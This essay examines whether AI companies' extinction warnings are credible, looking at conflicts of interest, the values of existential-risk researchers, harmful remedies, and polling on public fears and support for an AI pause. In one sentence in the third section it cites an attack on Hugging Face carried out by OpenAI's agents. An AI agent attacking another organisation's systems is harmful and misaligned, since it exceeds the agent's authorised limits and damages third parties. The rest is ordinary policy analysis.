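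Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. Customers may also conclude that a system capable of wiping out civilisation can handle everyday tasks such as answering email. But he accepts that a warning that serves as an advertisement can also be true, and Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere.

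A conflict of interest makes a warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Suppose you put the chance of AI doom at 5% before hearing from the companies. If insiders are three times as likely to raise the alarm when the danger is real as when it isn't, you should raise your estimate to about 14% when they do. If they would raise it equally often either way, because alarm attracts investors, you should stay at 5%. The accusation that the warnings are marketing can therefore cancel the insiders' testimony, but it doesn't affect the other reasons for worry.

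Seymour also has an objection that doesn't depend on anyone profiting from the warnings. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that researchers mistake a convenient description of its behaviour for an explanation of what causes it. But a system can do damage without an inner life, and the attack on Hugging Face was just as harmful whether or not OpenAI's agents wanted anything. He makes a better point, similar to Thorstad's, that an AI that behaves as if it had one goal won't necessarily acquire others.

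Some of the people who warn about AI doom have given up jobs or risked money to do so. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the shares. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that many of the experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction are independent of the industry. Independence is a matter of degree, since former employees often keep shares and academics who study the risk need grants.

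Other people gain from denying the risk. A company that would have to delay a product for safety tests is better off if voters think the tests are pointless. President Trump, who called the fears a hoax, has staked much of his economic policy on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he resists a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Anyone who discounts the warnings because of self-interest should discount the reassurances too. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September, which would be odd if their warnings were only meant to sell their products, although a slowdown agreed among the leading companies might also protect their lead.

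Several critics of the industry think the risk is real. Eight days before Seymour's essay, the same magazine published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the industry's concentrated power as the main obstacle to managing AI's existential risks. Futrelle (2026) calls for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over the human future. These writers see the companies' motives as a reason to take decisions about AI away from the companies.

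### A small field with unusual values

People without a financial stake can still be a poor sample of humanity. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that research on existential risk grew out of what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism holds that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being.
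- Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

Few people hold all three views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties, but this is weak evidence about existential risk researchers, most of whom never joined the association. Cremer and Kemp's stronger point is that the field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that very rich donors pay for much of it.

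These values affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal living without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. Ord hopes to avoid such disputes by having humanity make itself safe first and then take time to reflect on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is.

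Their objection is weaker against extinction, which they agree most people would want to avoid. Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes also doesn't depend on any of the three beliefs, since it counts people already alive. The objection is stronger against forms of AI doom that leave people alive. Duvenaud's very high estimate, for example, depends mostly on his view that a lively future without humans would be bad, which technical knowledge can't settle.

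The choice of AI as a priority started with very few people. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, adopted AI safety after a "shallow investigation" that consisted of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom or the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Consulting people who are already worried is a poor way to test whether a worry is justified, although there were few others to ask in the mid-2010s.

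### Remedies that do harm

Cremer and Kemp also worry about "response risk", the chance that measures against a catastrophe will do more harm than good. Bostrom has argued that preventing some future technologies from destroying civilisation might take constant surveillance of everyone, which an authoritarian government could exploit. Suppose such surveillance cut the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic from 3% to 1%, but had a 5% chance of producing a permanent tyranny. Someone who looked only at pandemics would call the policy a success, even though total existential risk would have roughly doubled, from 3% to 6%.

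Cremer and Kemp's other example is AI itself. Ord ranks it as the largest existential risk, yet *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe and does not call for delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp think this advice encourages people to build the technology they fear. Their criticism applies less now, since many of the people most worried about doom want a slowdown or a pause. But a pause could also do harm, for example by delaying medical treatments, so there is still the question of who may accept such a risk for everyone else.

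### What experts can and can't decide

The best argument for leaving priorities to experts is that the public doesn't know about some dangers. Almost nobody outside biology had heard of mirror bacteria before a group of scientists warned about them, so the danger would never have made a list chosen by popular vote.

Public rankings of familiar dangers aren't reliable either. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted from 14 to 16 August, 1,128 American adults chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list.

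| Likely cause of extinction | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| Asteroid | 22% | 19% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 16% | 12% | 18% |
| Death of the bees | 11% | 11% | 13% |

More people chose asteroids than AI. Yet even the superforecasters' low estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is over 400 times Ord's estimate of the chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth in the next century. Such an impact probably wouldn't kill everyone. Democrats were more than four times as likely as Republicans to choose climate change, so the order depends partly on party loyalty. Republicans may have chosen AI slightly more often only because fewer of them had used a choice on climate change.

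AI experts, however, don't agree on a clear order. Saeri and colleagues asked each of their experts to pick three of 24 AI risks as their main concerns for the next five years. If the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5% of the experts would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, was picked by 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities by 21.6%. The experts also chose only among AI risks, so their answers can't show whether AI should come before nuclear war.

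It would be sensible for experts to estimate how likely each disaster is and what would reduce the risk, and for the public to decide how much to give up to reduce it. Americans seem to want something like this. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), they said policy debates should focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values. But science and values are hard to separate. The Lancet Commission's scientists counted slower population growth as a gain in health, which is partly a judgement about what matters.

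*AI and the falling sky* argues for a "wide-angle lens" that takes AI doom seriously alongside other existential risks, AI's possible benefits and the injustice it may already be causing. Part of its case is that talk of AI doom distracts from present harms, but the experimental evidence for this is weak. The rest of the case doesn't depend on that claim. It concerns how the big risks compare and combine, and whether the benefits and harms of AI will be shared fairly, especially with groups that have already suffered discrimination. Suppose a pause in AI development delayed a malaria vaccine by two years. Most of the people who died as a result would be African children, while most of the people who argued for the pause would live in rich countries. Counting expected deaths would include those children without giving their parents a say in the decision.

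Extinction would kill the disadvantaged along with everyone else, so fairness doesn't settle the order of priorities either. But fairness does make it harder to justify a decision that only a few wealthy countries took part in.

### What Americans fear

After Coxon's post, many Americans said that AI might destroy humanity. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. His headline overstates the concern, since only 37% rated the risk above moderate.

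In the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, even though about half believed that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

A Quinnipiac poll found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

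### Worry, rank and price

Polls can measure whether people worry about a danger, put it first or would make sacrifices to reduce it, but the answer to one of these questions is little guide to the others. *The Argument* magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than voters in general to put AI in their top two (roughly 7% compared with 6%). The poll came three months before Coxon's post, which may have changed this.

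The 27% is less remarkable given that a quarter of Americans in another YouGov survey said climate change was likely to cause human extinction. Many people seem willing to say extinction is likely without living as if they believed it.

According to Marketplace, Chapman University's 2026 survey of fears ranked some fears about AI above climate change and others below it, so the reports that put AI above climate change are right about only some of those fears. AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both well above climate change, while AI replacing people at work and AI damaging personal relationships came slightly below it. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, so the list supports concern about failing institutions at least as much as concern about AI. Marketplace's correspondent suggested using the list to decide what to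 fix first, but the survey measured how frightened people were, and they may be frightened of problems that nobody can do much about.

Poll questions about what people would give up are harder to write. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But in the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported on 8 October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and for them a slowdown is a benefit rather than a sacrifice.

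Support for a halt also changes with the alternatives on offer.

- Just under two-thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI.
- In Politico's poll, which set the pause against AI's future benefits, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue.
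- When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down.

The AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. Most preferred mandatory standards to no regulation (78%), mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI (66%), and a ban to no regulation (63%). These answers give a consistent ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The ranking covers only AI policies, so someone could agree with it and still think that pandemics deserve more money.

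Pollsters would learn more by naming a price. In Jones's model, the best level of spending on AI safety is often at least 1% of GDP, which is about $900 a year for every American. Pollsters could ask whether people would pay that, and whether they would still support the spending if the money came from cancer research or the defence budget. None of these polls included such questions, so they are good evidence that AI belongs on the list of serious dangers but very weak evidence that it should come first.

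### People outside the United States

British answers differ. In a poll of 1,747 adults in Great Britain from 21 to 23 January 2022, YouGov (2022) found that 43% chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, 42% climate change and 30% a pandemic. Russia invaded Ukraine a month later, so the invasion doesn't explain the fear of nuclear war. Climate change divided British voters too, with 61% of Labour voters and 30% of Conservatives choosing it. Few Britons named AI in the later Rethink Priorities survey. In another YouGov survey, 47% of Britons thought that humanity would never die out or would last at least another 1,000 years.

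All of these British surveys came before the autumn of 2026, and opinion may have changed since. Attitudes to AI also vary widely among rich countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

The United States and Britain together have about 5% of the world's people. A ranking based on polls in those two countries would be more representative than one drawn up in Oxford and San Francisco, but it would still leave out the views of nearly everyone who would die in a global catastrophe.

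Cremer and Kemp favour deliberation, in which ordinary people hear evidence and argue before they decide. An assembly of a few hundred people chosen by lot from many countries could divide a fixed budget among AI, nuclear war, pandemics and the rest, which no poll has done. Its organisers would have a lot of influence, though, by choosing the speakers. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares studied became more worried about AI doom after hearing one invited advocate for an evening. An assembly would need to hear from people who think AI doom is unlikely, and from specialists in the other dangers, before it voted on the budget.
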